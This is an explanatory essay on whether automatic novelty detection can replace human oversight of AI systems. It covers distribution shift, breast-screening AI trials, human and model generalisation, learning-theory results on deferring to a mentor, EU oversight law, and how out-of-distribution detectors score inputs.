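# Human oversight of AI in unfamiliar situations, and whether automatic novelty detection can replace it

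## What a human reviewer and a novelty detector each do

Human oversight of an AI system means that at least one person supervises it and usually has the authority to change what it does. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses roughly this definition. Oversight matters most when a system receives something unlike the examples it learned from, because its past record is then a poor guide to what it will do. The usual safeguard is to hand such cases to a person, but people are slow and expensive. Since about 2016, researchers have published many novelty detectors, which score each input for unfamiliarity and flag those beyond a threshold. Whether a detector could replace the person depends on what the person does.

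In Britain's National Health Service, two people read each breast-screening mammogram, and a panel usually settles their disagreements. Google has built a system intended to replace the second reader. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested it on past mammograms from 115,973 women, then ran it alongside the usual readers at 12 sites without letting its output affect anyone's care. On the past mammograms, it flagged 54.1% of the cancers found within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but it also raised slightly more false alarms.

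The system recalled (called back for further tests) 6.3% of the women scanned on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer Hologic model. The women were not randomly assigned to scanners, and only 4,692 had the newer machine, compared with 77,840 who had the older one, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the women who attended each site. Kelly and colleagues attributed the gap to the change of machine.

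### Why accuracy does not travel

A model of this kind learns from examples with known answers. Its training distribution is the range and frequency of cases in those examples, including which machines took the images, how old the women were, and how often cancer was present. Developers then measure the model's accuracy on cases they held back from training.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a model's test results can be trusted. Testing a model f on n cases gives an average penalty for wrong answers, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). A hospital wants to know the expected penalty, E[L(f(X), Y)], over its future patients. With enough cases, the average approaches this expected penalty, provided that the test cases and future patients come from the same distribution. If they come from different distributions, the average instead approaches the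 expected penalty for the population the test cases came from.

The error can be very large. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that chest X-ray models did well on held-back images from their own dataset but consistently badly on other datasets. The best model trained on one public collection had a sensitivity of 0.001 on another, so it missed almost every abnormality. Across the models, measures that depend on a cut-off between "normal" and "abnormal" fell much further than the measure of how well a model ranks cases from least to most suspicious.

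Google's system showed the same pattern when it went live in 2023 with a cut-off based on data from 2016. It recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. It ranked cases as well as it had on the older data, scoring a breast with cancer higher than one without about 98% of the time. After about two weeks the researchers moved the cut-off, and the rates in the following weeks were 6.7% and 10%. They found the problem, which no single mammogram would have revealed, by comparing recall rates over many women.

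### Kinds of unfamiliar case

A distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it receives in use. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs in source or kind from the training data. Two types of shift call for different responses.

In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but their correct answers stay the same (P(X) changes while P(Y|X) does not). The new scanner is an example, since a tumour is still a tumour whichever machine took the picture. A semantic shift introduces a kind of case for which the model has no correct answer to give. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an airplane shown to a classifier that can only output "cat" or "dog". A better cut-off cannot help there, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) argues that the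 model should make no prediction.

Unfamiliar inputs are also divided into near OOD, which closely resemble the training cases, and far OOD, which plainly do not. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) built a test around a model that sorts one type of brain MRI scan into "cognitively normal" or "Alzheimer's disease". For covariate shift, they used scans from a scanner model they had kept out of training. They counted scans of brains with stroke damage or large tumours as near OOD, and scans of the heart and abdomen as far OOD. The near cases worry them most because a detector that misses one could let a misdiagnosis through, whereas an abdominal scan among brain scans is hard to overlook.

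The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Gutbrod and colleagues also had CT scans of the same patients. The right answers were unchanged, so strictly this was a covariate shift, but they classed the scans as near OOD because brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT and they expected the model to be unreliable. The disagreement about the new scanner itself matters more. *COOkeD* (2025) describes a convention in which detection researchers count covariate-shifted inputs as familiar, because the model should be able to handle them. Gutbrod and colleagues reply that in medicine, where training data are scarce, the model often can't, and that a detector should pick up the change. A hospital that buys a detector needs to know which convention its makers followed, because under the first, flagging the new scanner counts as a mistake.

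An outlier can be a rare case from the same source as the training data, such as an image of a very unusual breast taken on the usual machine. Li and colleagues point out that an outlier need not mean that anything has shifted.

### In, on and out of the loop

"Human in the loop" has several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and machine learning, where the person supplies training data. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that writers now use the phrase mainly to make a system sound safe.

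In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) draw a cleaner distinction based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the system then produces no output, the person is in the loop. If the output takes effect anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is on the loop. Baum and Laux compare being in the loop to a gate and being on the loop to a switch. A program that acts once someone approves may look like one that acts unless someone objects within a minute, but if the person isn't paying attention, the first program stops and the second runs. People are out of the loop when the system acts first and nobody is in a position to stop it.

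In screening, a radiologist is in the loop if no recall letter goes out without her signature. She is on the loop if letters go out automatically unless she withdraws them. She is out of the loop if the software clears a scan as normal and no one reviews it. *TRUST* (2026) studies software of this last kind, which certifies some screening cases for dismissal, and tests how safe it remains when moved to another institution.

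Baum and Laux also count someone as "on the loop" if they read the logs once a week or set limits in advance, as an engineer does for a car's emergency brake that acts too fast for any driver to intervene. Such a person can correct the process, but has no more influence over a decision already taken than someone out of the loop.

Some authors include the level of risk in their definitions of oversight terms. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), for instance, reserves "on the loop" for low-risk systems. That is advice about which arrangement to choose, and it is better kept out of the definition because people use on-the-loop supervision for high-risk systems too.

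### Three jobs

None of these positions guarantees that the person does anything useful. Baum and Laux describe someone who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without thinking. That person is in the loop by any definition but isn't overseeing anything. A good overseer has three jobs: noticing that a case is unusual, judging what it means and what to do about it, and making the decision, with the authority to have it carried out and the duty to answer for it.

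The EU's AI Act requires all three for high-risk systems, though not under these names. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the Act's text on human oversight, overseers must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it.

Suppose a radiographer notices that images from the new scanner look smoother than before. A radiologist and a physicist judge whether the smoothness could mislead the software, and whether to adjust the cut-off or retrain the model. Meanwhile, the head of the service suspends the software and explains the longer waiting times to the health authority. In a small clinic one person may do all of this, which is perhaps why these jobs are easily confused. But they can fail separately. For example, the radiographer may be right but have no power to suspend the software.

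A novelty detector does only part of the noticing. It can give the smoother images a high score, but the score doesn't indicate whether the smoothness matters, or whether the remedy is a new cut-off, a second scan or nothing. An automated reviewer, a model that judges whether another system's output is acceptable, tries to make those judgements in familiar and unfamiliar cases alike, but may make them badly. Neither gains authority by being accurate. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) worked in defence surveillance, where national law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions however capable the software is.

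### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a detector's flag should not be treated as a warning of error.

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar case** | A healthy breast on the older scanner; the system does not recall the woman | A cancer on an ordinary mammogram; the human readers catch it and the system passes it |
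| **Unfamiliar case** | A healthy breast on the newer scanner; the system does not recall the woman | A brain with a tumour, given to a model that can only answer "normal" or "Alzheimer's" |

The Google system got a fair number of familiar images wrong and unfamiliar ones right. Kelly and colleagues report that it flagged 91.3% of the cancers that ordinary screening had found, so it missed nearly one in eleven, on images that had passed all its entry checks. It did not flag 89% of the women scanned on the newer machine, and since fewer than 2 in 100 women in the whole study had cancer, it was almost certainly right about nearly all of them. A detector that flagged every image from that machine would have sent radiologists thousands of cases that they didn't need to review.

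There is also no natural line between the rows. Guérin and colleagues tested a classifier of small photographs on progressively brighter versions of the pictures. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step, the photographs had visibly changed, but the model still got four in five right. Whether those photographs were already OOD depends on where one chooses to draw the line. A cell is empty only for wholly new classes, because the model cannot be right about a class that it lacks.

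They then measured how much a flawless detector would improve safety. Because they knew where each test image came from, they could simulate a detector that flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar one, and they counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. It did best on new classes, where the median share of errors caught was below 93%. It did worse on images whose appearance had changed and on images that someone had altered to fool the model.

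Even that 93% is probably too high. It depends on how many new-class images the testers include, because each one is an error that the perfect detector always catches. When new classes are rare, most errors are on familiar classes. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes, and the model errs on 6.3% of the rest, as this classifier did on unaltered photographs, it makes about 724 errors in total. The perfect detector catches 100 of them, or about one in seven.

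Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, whatever the source of the input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) discusses the distinction between model errors and unfamiliar inputs for aircraft that land by camera. Judging monitors by the errors they catch seems right for testing, but novelty is still useful in operation. When a decision has to be made, nobody knows whether the model is right, while software can at least estimate whether the case is unfamiliar without knowing the right answer. The model's accuracy on unfamiliar cases also hasn't been measured, which is a reason for care even if the model turns out to have been right.

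### The proposal

The proposal is that software should detect unfamiliar cases so that people no longer need to review everything. In the stronger version, no person is involved, and a flagged case triggers an automatic response such as a refusal or a request for a new scan. In the weaker version, the system defers, meaning it passes flagged cases to a person and handles the rest alone.

Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* agreed that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to build up confidence first and then "incrementally release the human". One attraction is less work for people. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, lists reductions in reading workload of 38% to 63% when software sorts the scans, and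 adds that the size of the reduction depends on the threshold the operator chooses. However, the software sorts scans by how suspicious they look, and a scan can be unfamiliar without looking suspicious.

Under deferral, the threshold also determines which cases a person reviews: only the flagged ones, unless someone also monitors the whole system. The weaker version therefore relies on the detector flagging the cases that matter, on unflagged errors being few or mild enough to tolerate, and on the reviewer being better placed than the model to judge the flagged cases.

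Google's system already includes a crude form of novelty detection. Fixed rules exclude mammograms with missing or extra views, images below a certain size, and women with breast implants. In the workflow that Kelly and colleagues propose, two human readers still read these cases. The rules they list do not mention the scanner model, and images from the newer machine were not excluded.

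## Deciding which unfamiliar cases need a person

There are three reasons to hand an unfamiliar case to a person. The person may be better at it than the model, asking may be the cautious choice when a mistake can't be undone, or the decision may need somebody with the authority to make it and the duty to explain it. Any of these reasons can apply without the others, so it helps to check for each one separately.

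### Are people better at unfamiliar cases?

In 2018 there was good experimental support for this. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three well-known image classifiers on pictures degraded in 12 ways, including blurring, rotation and random noise. Each person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of noise, and chose one of 16 categories such as dog, car or chair. There were 82,880 trials, although most of the experiments had only five or six observers. The classifiers had learned from ordinary photographs, so the degraded pictures were covariate shifts, meaning that the images changed but their correct categories did not.

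People and classifiers did about equally well on greyscale pictures and pictures with altered colours. People did better on every other distortion, slightly for low contrast and by more for blur, rotation and noise. One classifier labelled very noisy pictures "bottle" almost regardless of what they showed, while people spread their guesses fairly evenly over the categories.

The researchers then trained new networks on the distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin, but the gain rarely carried over to others. Uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise look much alike to people, yet a network trained on either scored close to chance on the other. Training on every distortion except one of these two hardly helped with the one left out. The network got 11% to 14% of those pictures right, compared with about 6% for guessing and more than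 70% for a network trained on that noise. Developers could prepare a model for the shifts they foresaw, but people seemed to cope with unforeseen ones.

Three years later, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, with 85,120 human trials. The standard classifiers, trained on about a million photographs, got between 40% and 62% of the pictures right. Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million, got 82.9%, well above the human average. The best models now beat people on 12 of the 17 sets. People stayed ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

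The amount of training data mattered more than the design of the network. The larger models may have learned to generalise, or fewer of the pictures may have been unfamiliar to them. Geirhos and colleagues thought that the 400 million captioned images used to train the model CLIP probably included few of the exact distortions, but more greyscale and low-contrast images than the standard classifiers' training data. Under either explanation, an advantage that people have over one version of a model may disappear in the next, so whoever sets up oversight has to repeat the comparison for each new version.

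The human scores also probably understate what people can do. The researchers allowed people only 200 milliseconds per picture so that they, like the networks, would have to answer from a single pass. A radiologist can look for as long as she likes. The 2021 result therefore shows that the old evidence for human superiority no longer holds, but not that models beat people who look carefully.

### A less accurate reviewer can still be useful

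The 2021 study also measured whether people and models failed on the same pictures. Suppose that two judges are right with probabilities p and q. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the pictures. Call the share actually observed o. Error consistency is then

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e),

which is 0 when the errors overlap no more than chance would predict and 1 when the judges fail on exactly the same pictures. The correction matters because two judges who are each right 95% of the time will agree in this sense on 90.5% of pictures by chance alone.

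Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had an error consistency with people of 0.169. CLIP had the highest, at 0.281. Two standard networks with different designs but the same training pictures reached 0.74 with each other on sketches. So a person may catch some of the errors of a more accurate model, and more of them than a second model trained on the same data would.

But this only helps if someone can tell whether to believe the model or the reviewer when they disagree. If the reviewer decides every flagged case on her own judgement, accuracy on those cases will match her own, so it will fall if the model was better. Deciding whether she should see a case is separate from deciding whether her answer should replace the model's or be combined with it.

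### Puzzles that are new to everyone

Distorted pictures change how familiar objects look. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is closer to a new kind of task. The games take place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, the designers avoided words, numbers, cultural symbols and resemblance to existing games, and deliberately made the private test games unlike the public ones.

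The score rewards learning quickly. If a fairly efficient human solver needed h actions for a level and the model needed a actions, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, capped slightly above 1. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, and a level the model never completes scores zero. A total of 0.5% therefore doesn't mean that the model finished one game in 200.

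Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 achieved that score, the best at launch, and the other three models listed scored 0.40% or less. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). This is the figure to compare with the earlier one, because it comes from the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With that harness and its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human solver on 96% of the levels.

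The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games reflects how it chose them. It tried each game on ten members of the public and considered only games that at least two of them finished. A typical player would not solve them all. The human baseline for a level also leaves out everyone who failed to complete it. The best model in its best arrangement is therefore probably ahead of an ordinary person on these puzzles, and they can no longer support a general claim that people handle novelty better.

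A model's performance on unfamiliar tasks depends a good deal on its harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels once the company let it retain its reasoning and condense its history. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that Astra's 99.9% depended on proprietary scaffolding that rival developers cannot use. That complaint is fair when ranking companies, but for an organisation deciding when to involve a person, the useful score is the one for the harness it will run. A benchmark score from a different harness may be far too high or far too low.

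The machine isn't always cheaper, either. The Standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while human testers cost roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

I think such puzzles show little about judgement at work. ARC Prize openly acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real situations often lack. A player also finds out at once whether a level is solved, and can restart it. A radiologist looking at a strange shadow can't try out three diagnoses to see which is correct, and she may not learn for years whether she was right.

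The reviewer may, however, have information that the model doesn't, from earlier scans, a colleague or the patient. In practice this is probably the more durable human advantage, but it shrinks if the model receives the same records and disappears if the reviewer sees only the image and the model's score.

### Asking before doing something irreversible

The argument from caution applies even if the person is no cleverer than the model. Learning systems usually learn by trying things. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm. But an agent that tries every option will eventually try one that does irreparable harm. The alternative is for the agent to ask a person before it acts.

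Cohen and Hutter, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), worked out what this could achieve for an idealised agent. The agent holds many models of how the world might work and gives each a probability in the light of its experience. It collects the most probable models into a set M, stopping when their combined probability passes a level that the designers choose. It then looks for the policy π whose expected reward V is highest under the least favourable model ν in the set:

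max over π of (min over ν in M of V(π, ν)).

In an unfamiliar situation, the agent has not yet seen enough to rule out models in which an action ends badly, so the action's worst-case value is low. If the mentor seems likely to do better, the agent lets the mentor choose the action and uses the result as evidence about which models to drop.

Cohen and Hutter prove that if this agent is pessimistic enough, the probability that it causes a given kind of unprecedented event is no higher than whatever small limit the designers choose, even if they never thought of the event. They also prove that the agent's performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's, while the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. However, the agent is just as reluctant to do new things that would have been good, and no real computer could carry out the full calculation.

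Plaut and colleagues, who wrote *Avoiding Catastrophe*, set up a simpler problem. In each round t the agent sees a situation s and either takes an action a or asks the mentor. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of getting through that round without catastrophe. The chance of getting through all of them is the product

μ(s₁, a₁) × μ(s₂, a₂) × … × μ(s_T, a_T).

Small risks compound quickly over repeated rounds. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

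Their agent generalises between similar situations. It assumes that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with a loss of safety no greater than a constant times the distance between them. The agent takes an action if the mentor has recommended it in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. It works roughly like a novelty detector that refers unfamiliar cases to a person.

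The result is that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor in a fixed share of rounds forever or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable, the agent can ask in a share of rounds that approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The amount by which it falls short of the mentor's safety also approaches zero.

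### What the guarantees assume

Both results measure the agent against the mentor, so the guarantee doesn't protect against a fatal action that the mentor would approve. The mentor doesn't have to be the best available judge, but must be competent enough to recognise and avoid disaster. The mentor may not be able to do that in a case that is new to everybody.

The mentor doesn't have to be human, since Cohen and Hutter also allow for a policy already known to be safe. This matters for the proposal to do without people, because caution alone supports an automatic response wherever a safe one exists. A screening programme can automatically order another scan, for example, but a car in the middle of a motorway has no such option, because stopping there may be as dangerous as driving on.

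Answers also take time. In the mathematics, nothing happens until the mentor answers, but in practice a question may need an answer within half a second, or may arrive on a Friday evening. Unfamiliar cases also tend to come in batches. When a clinic installs a new scanner, every image from it is new on the same day, and questions queue up for the staff. Under the theory, requests eventually become rare, but that doesn't help the staff in the first month, and it is less assured if the clinic keeps changing its equipment.

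The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues' method needs a measure of distance under which nearby situations call for similar actions. Comparing images pixel by pixel doesn't provide one. Two mammograms can be almost identical except for a small tumour, while a brighter copy of a dog photograph differs at every pixel but still shows the same dog. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't need a measure of distance, but to match its mentor it needs the true model of the world to be among those it starts with.

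If the agent wrongly treats a situation as familiar, it doesn't ask for help, so even an excellent mentor can't provide it, and nothing in the arrangement reveals the mistake. The formal argument is therefore a good reason to build a way of asking for help, but it assumes that the agent can recognize unfamiliar situations, which is the hardest part to build.

### Who has the authority to decide

Legal rules about who must decide generally don't depend on whether a case is unfamiliar. The oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act apply to whole categories of high-risk use. Providers must match the measures to the risk and the setting, and enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras, two competent people must separately confirm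 a match before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices.

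Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that other law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

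If a lender's software decides ordinary applications and passes the strange ones to staff, an ordinary applicant whom the software refuses has still received a fully automated decision. The lender needs one of the exceptions that allow such decisions, and it usually has to give the applicant a way to reach a person. The applicant starts that review, and a low novelty score is not a reason to refuse it. Similarly, California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone requires an employer to involve a person even when the software classifies the dismissal as routine.

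### Does a required person make anyone safer?

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, such as spotting and overriding bad recommendations. If the overseer doesn't catch the errors, the rule provides no protection. But officials can still answer objections by pointing to the human in charge, so a faulty algorithm that might have met resistance goes into use.

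Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a given decision at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public should be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish objects that human operators can take the blame for events they had little control over. She compares the operator to the part of a car that is designed to crumple in a crash, except that a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the organisation behind it rather than the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, used to flying with automation, suddenly had control in conditions they rarely met, and much of the attention afterwards went to their mistakes.

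This is an uncomfortable precedent for sending unfamiliar cases to people. The software handles the easy cases, which could keep a reviewer in practice, and the reviewer gets the hard ones, perhaps with little time or context. She is also accountable for the decision if things go wrong.

Both objections have had replies. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are fallible and proposes designing oversight to allow for their mistakes, much as democracies limit and check their officials. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be there to give reasons or to treat the affected person with respect, as well as to correct errors. An official who hears an appeal can give reasons and show respect even if she doesn't raise the average accuracy of decisions.

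Green seems right about rules justified only by safety. If a rule assumes that a person will catch errors, somebody should measure whether the person does. His objection has less force against a right to be heard by a person, which doesn't depend on that person being more accurate than the AI. But that right is worth little unless the official hearing the case has real power to change the outcome.

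The best reply to Elish is probably to assign blame according to how much control each person has. The AI Act starts to do this by placing its main duties on the companies that provide and use a system. Within a hospital, the person who answers for a screening program should be whoever can suspend it and pay for more reviewers, not the radiologist who had 40 seconds to read the scan.

### Questions for sorting cases

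A sensible first question is whether someone must answer for the result, because the law or the organisation's own duties may already require a person. If a person must make the decision or hear an appeal, that requirement applies whether or not the case is familiar. The organisation then has to work out how to give that person enough time, information and power.

If nobody has to answer in this way, the next questions are whether the action can be undone and how much harm it would do in the meantime. A wrongly filtered newsletter and a wrongly frozen bank account can both be restored, but the frozen account may leave somebody unable to pay rent. When the harm would be small and reversible, letting the model act and correcting it later is often better than asking a person first, since the mistake is also something to learn from. A risk of serious, irreversible harm justifies stopping even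 when the model is probably right.

Stopping is not yet a reason to involve a person. That depends on the time available and on whether the person knows more. If the decision can't wait, people have to make their choices in advance, by setting limits and choosing the fallback. If it can wait, the reviewer should have something that the model lacks, which may be skill, information or the ability to go and find out. When she has none of these, another test or a refusal may do more good than her opinion. (Tasks whose results no person can assess are a harder problem still.)

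Below are possible answers for four invented cases. These answers are judgements, and a particular hospital or bank might reasonably reach different ones.

| Unfamiliar case | Harm, and whether it can be undone | Time | Does a person know more? | Must someone answer for it? | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newsletter in an odd format reaches a spam filter | Small; the user can recover it | Hours | Yes, the recipient does | No | Let the filter act and let the user correct it |
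| An unknown object lies in front of a car | Possibly fatal | Under a second | Perhaps, but too late | Yes, the companies responsible | Engineers choose the fallback in advance |
| A mammogram comes from a new type of scanner | A missed cancer may be impossible to put right | Days | Probably, with earlier scans and a physicist's advice | Yes, the screening service | Human readers decide until the service has tested the software on the new machine |
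| A loan applicant has an unusual work history | Serious; a later approval may repair only part of it | Days | Yes, if staff can ask for documents | Yes, the lender | A member of staff decides, with power to depart from the score |

The scanner case also shows that the need for a reader can change while the images stay the same. Once the service has tested the software on a few thousand scans from the new machine, it no longer has to send every image to a reader just because the machine is new, although it is still responsible for the results.

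## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is to a classifier

A system that refers unfamiliar cases to a person needs software that can recognise them. For image classifiers, developers usually build this detector on top of the trained classifier. Comparing raw pixels works badly, so the detector instead uses the much shorter list of numbers that the classifier computes from each image to tell its classes apart.

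### From an image to a flag

A classifier works in stages. Most of its layers turn the image into a list of numbers called features; ResNet-50, a common network, produces 2,048 of them. The last layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, which is higher when the image looks more like that class. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

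p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A detector reduces the features, logits or probabilities for an image x to one score S(x), and flags the image if S(x) ≥ λ, the threshold. To set the threshold, the developer scores familiar images that the classifier did not train on. With 1,000 such images, placing the threshold just below the 50 highest scores gives a false alarm rate of about 5%. Because this method uses no unfamiliar images, it doesn't measure how many of them the detector will miss.

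Researchers need unfamiliar images to compare detectors. Their usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Another is the miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images that a detector fails to flag when its threshold is set to flag 5% of familiar images. A detector that guessed at random would have an AUROC of 0.5 and a miss rate of 95%.

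In the formulas that follow, a higher score means a less familiar image. Many papers use the opposite sign.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using the classifier's top probability, known as the maximum softmax probability. As an unfamiliarity score it becomes

S(x) = 1 − max over c of p_c.

The idea is that a classifier should be more confident about images like those it was trained on. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier already computes the probabilities. Li and colleagues observe that it is still competitive with more elaborate methods.

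Its main weakness is that softmax divides all the probability among the classes the model has. A classifier whose only classes are "normal" and "Alzheimer's disease" must split 100% between them, even for a brain with a tumour. If the tumour makes the scan look more like one class than the other, the top probability may be close to 100%. The score also flags familiar images that are hard to classify, such as a scan that is borderline between the two classes.

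Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. If a three-class classifier gives one image the logits (6, 1, 0) and another (3, −2, −3), every logit for the second image is 3 lower. In the softmax formula, this multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, exp(−3), which cancels. Both images therefore get a highest probability of 0.991.

The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the level. In its simplest form it is

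S(x) = −log Σ_c exp(z_c).

For the first image, the sum is exp(6) + exp(1) + exp(0), or about 407, and its logarithm is 6.01. For the second, the sum is about 20.3 and its logarithm is 3.01. The energy scores are therefore −6.01 and −3.01, and a threshold of −4 would flag the second image and pass the first. When one class dominates, as here, the logarithm is very close to the largest logit. Some detectors use the largest logit instead.

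The energy score can also fail to distinguish images that softmax confidence separates easily. An image with logits (5.3, 5.3, 0) has a log-sum-exp of 6.00, almost the same as the first image's, although the classifier is split between two classes and its top probability is only 0.50.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the level of the logits reflects familiarity, either. The training penalty depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same number to all of an image's logits leaves the penalty unchanged. In practice, familiar images do tend to get higher logits. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods on four image-recognition tasks. The energy score performed better than softmax confidence on far OOD in all four tasks, but slightly worse on near OOD in three.

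### Scores from the features

A detector can also measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The best-known version, from Kimin Lee and colleagues in 2018, uses the Mahalanobis distance. The developer runs the training images through the network and computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class. The developer also computes a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. For a new image with features h, the score is

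S(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, with each direction scaled by how much familiar images vary along it. Suppose there were only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image 3 units from the nearest mean on the first feature scores 3²/1² = 9, while an image 3 units away on the second scores 3²/10² = 0.09.

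Setup takes one pass through the training data, and scoring each new image afterwards takes little compute. But the detector can only use differences that the classifier has learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing. A network can learn to tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs.

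Even when the features contain a useful difference, thousands of irrelevant ones may obscure it. Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best revealed a given collection of unfamiliar images, which raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. However, they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on others.

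Two adjustments help and require no unfamiliar examples. Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to the same length before fitting the means. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the classes together, so that directions in which all the data varies count for less.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, show how much such details can matter. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, they found 655 validation photographs that belong to none of the classes. One example is a Denison barb, an aquarium fish that was originally labelled an electric ray. These photographs are very near OOD, since they had already passed one human check. On features from the large network DINOv3-7B, at a 5% false alarm rate, the plain Mahalanobis detector missed 93.0% of them, about as many as guessing would.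 Scaling the features reduced this to 74.8%, and both adjustments together reduced it to 64.4%.

A nearest-neighbour detector drops the assumption that each class forms a single cloud. It stores the features of every training image, and the score is the distance from the new image's features to the k-th closest stored vector:

S(x) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖.

Using the k-th nearest neighbour, rather than the nearest, stops one stray training image from making a strange input look familiar. The method suits a class made up of several separate groups, such as mammograms from two kinds of machine.

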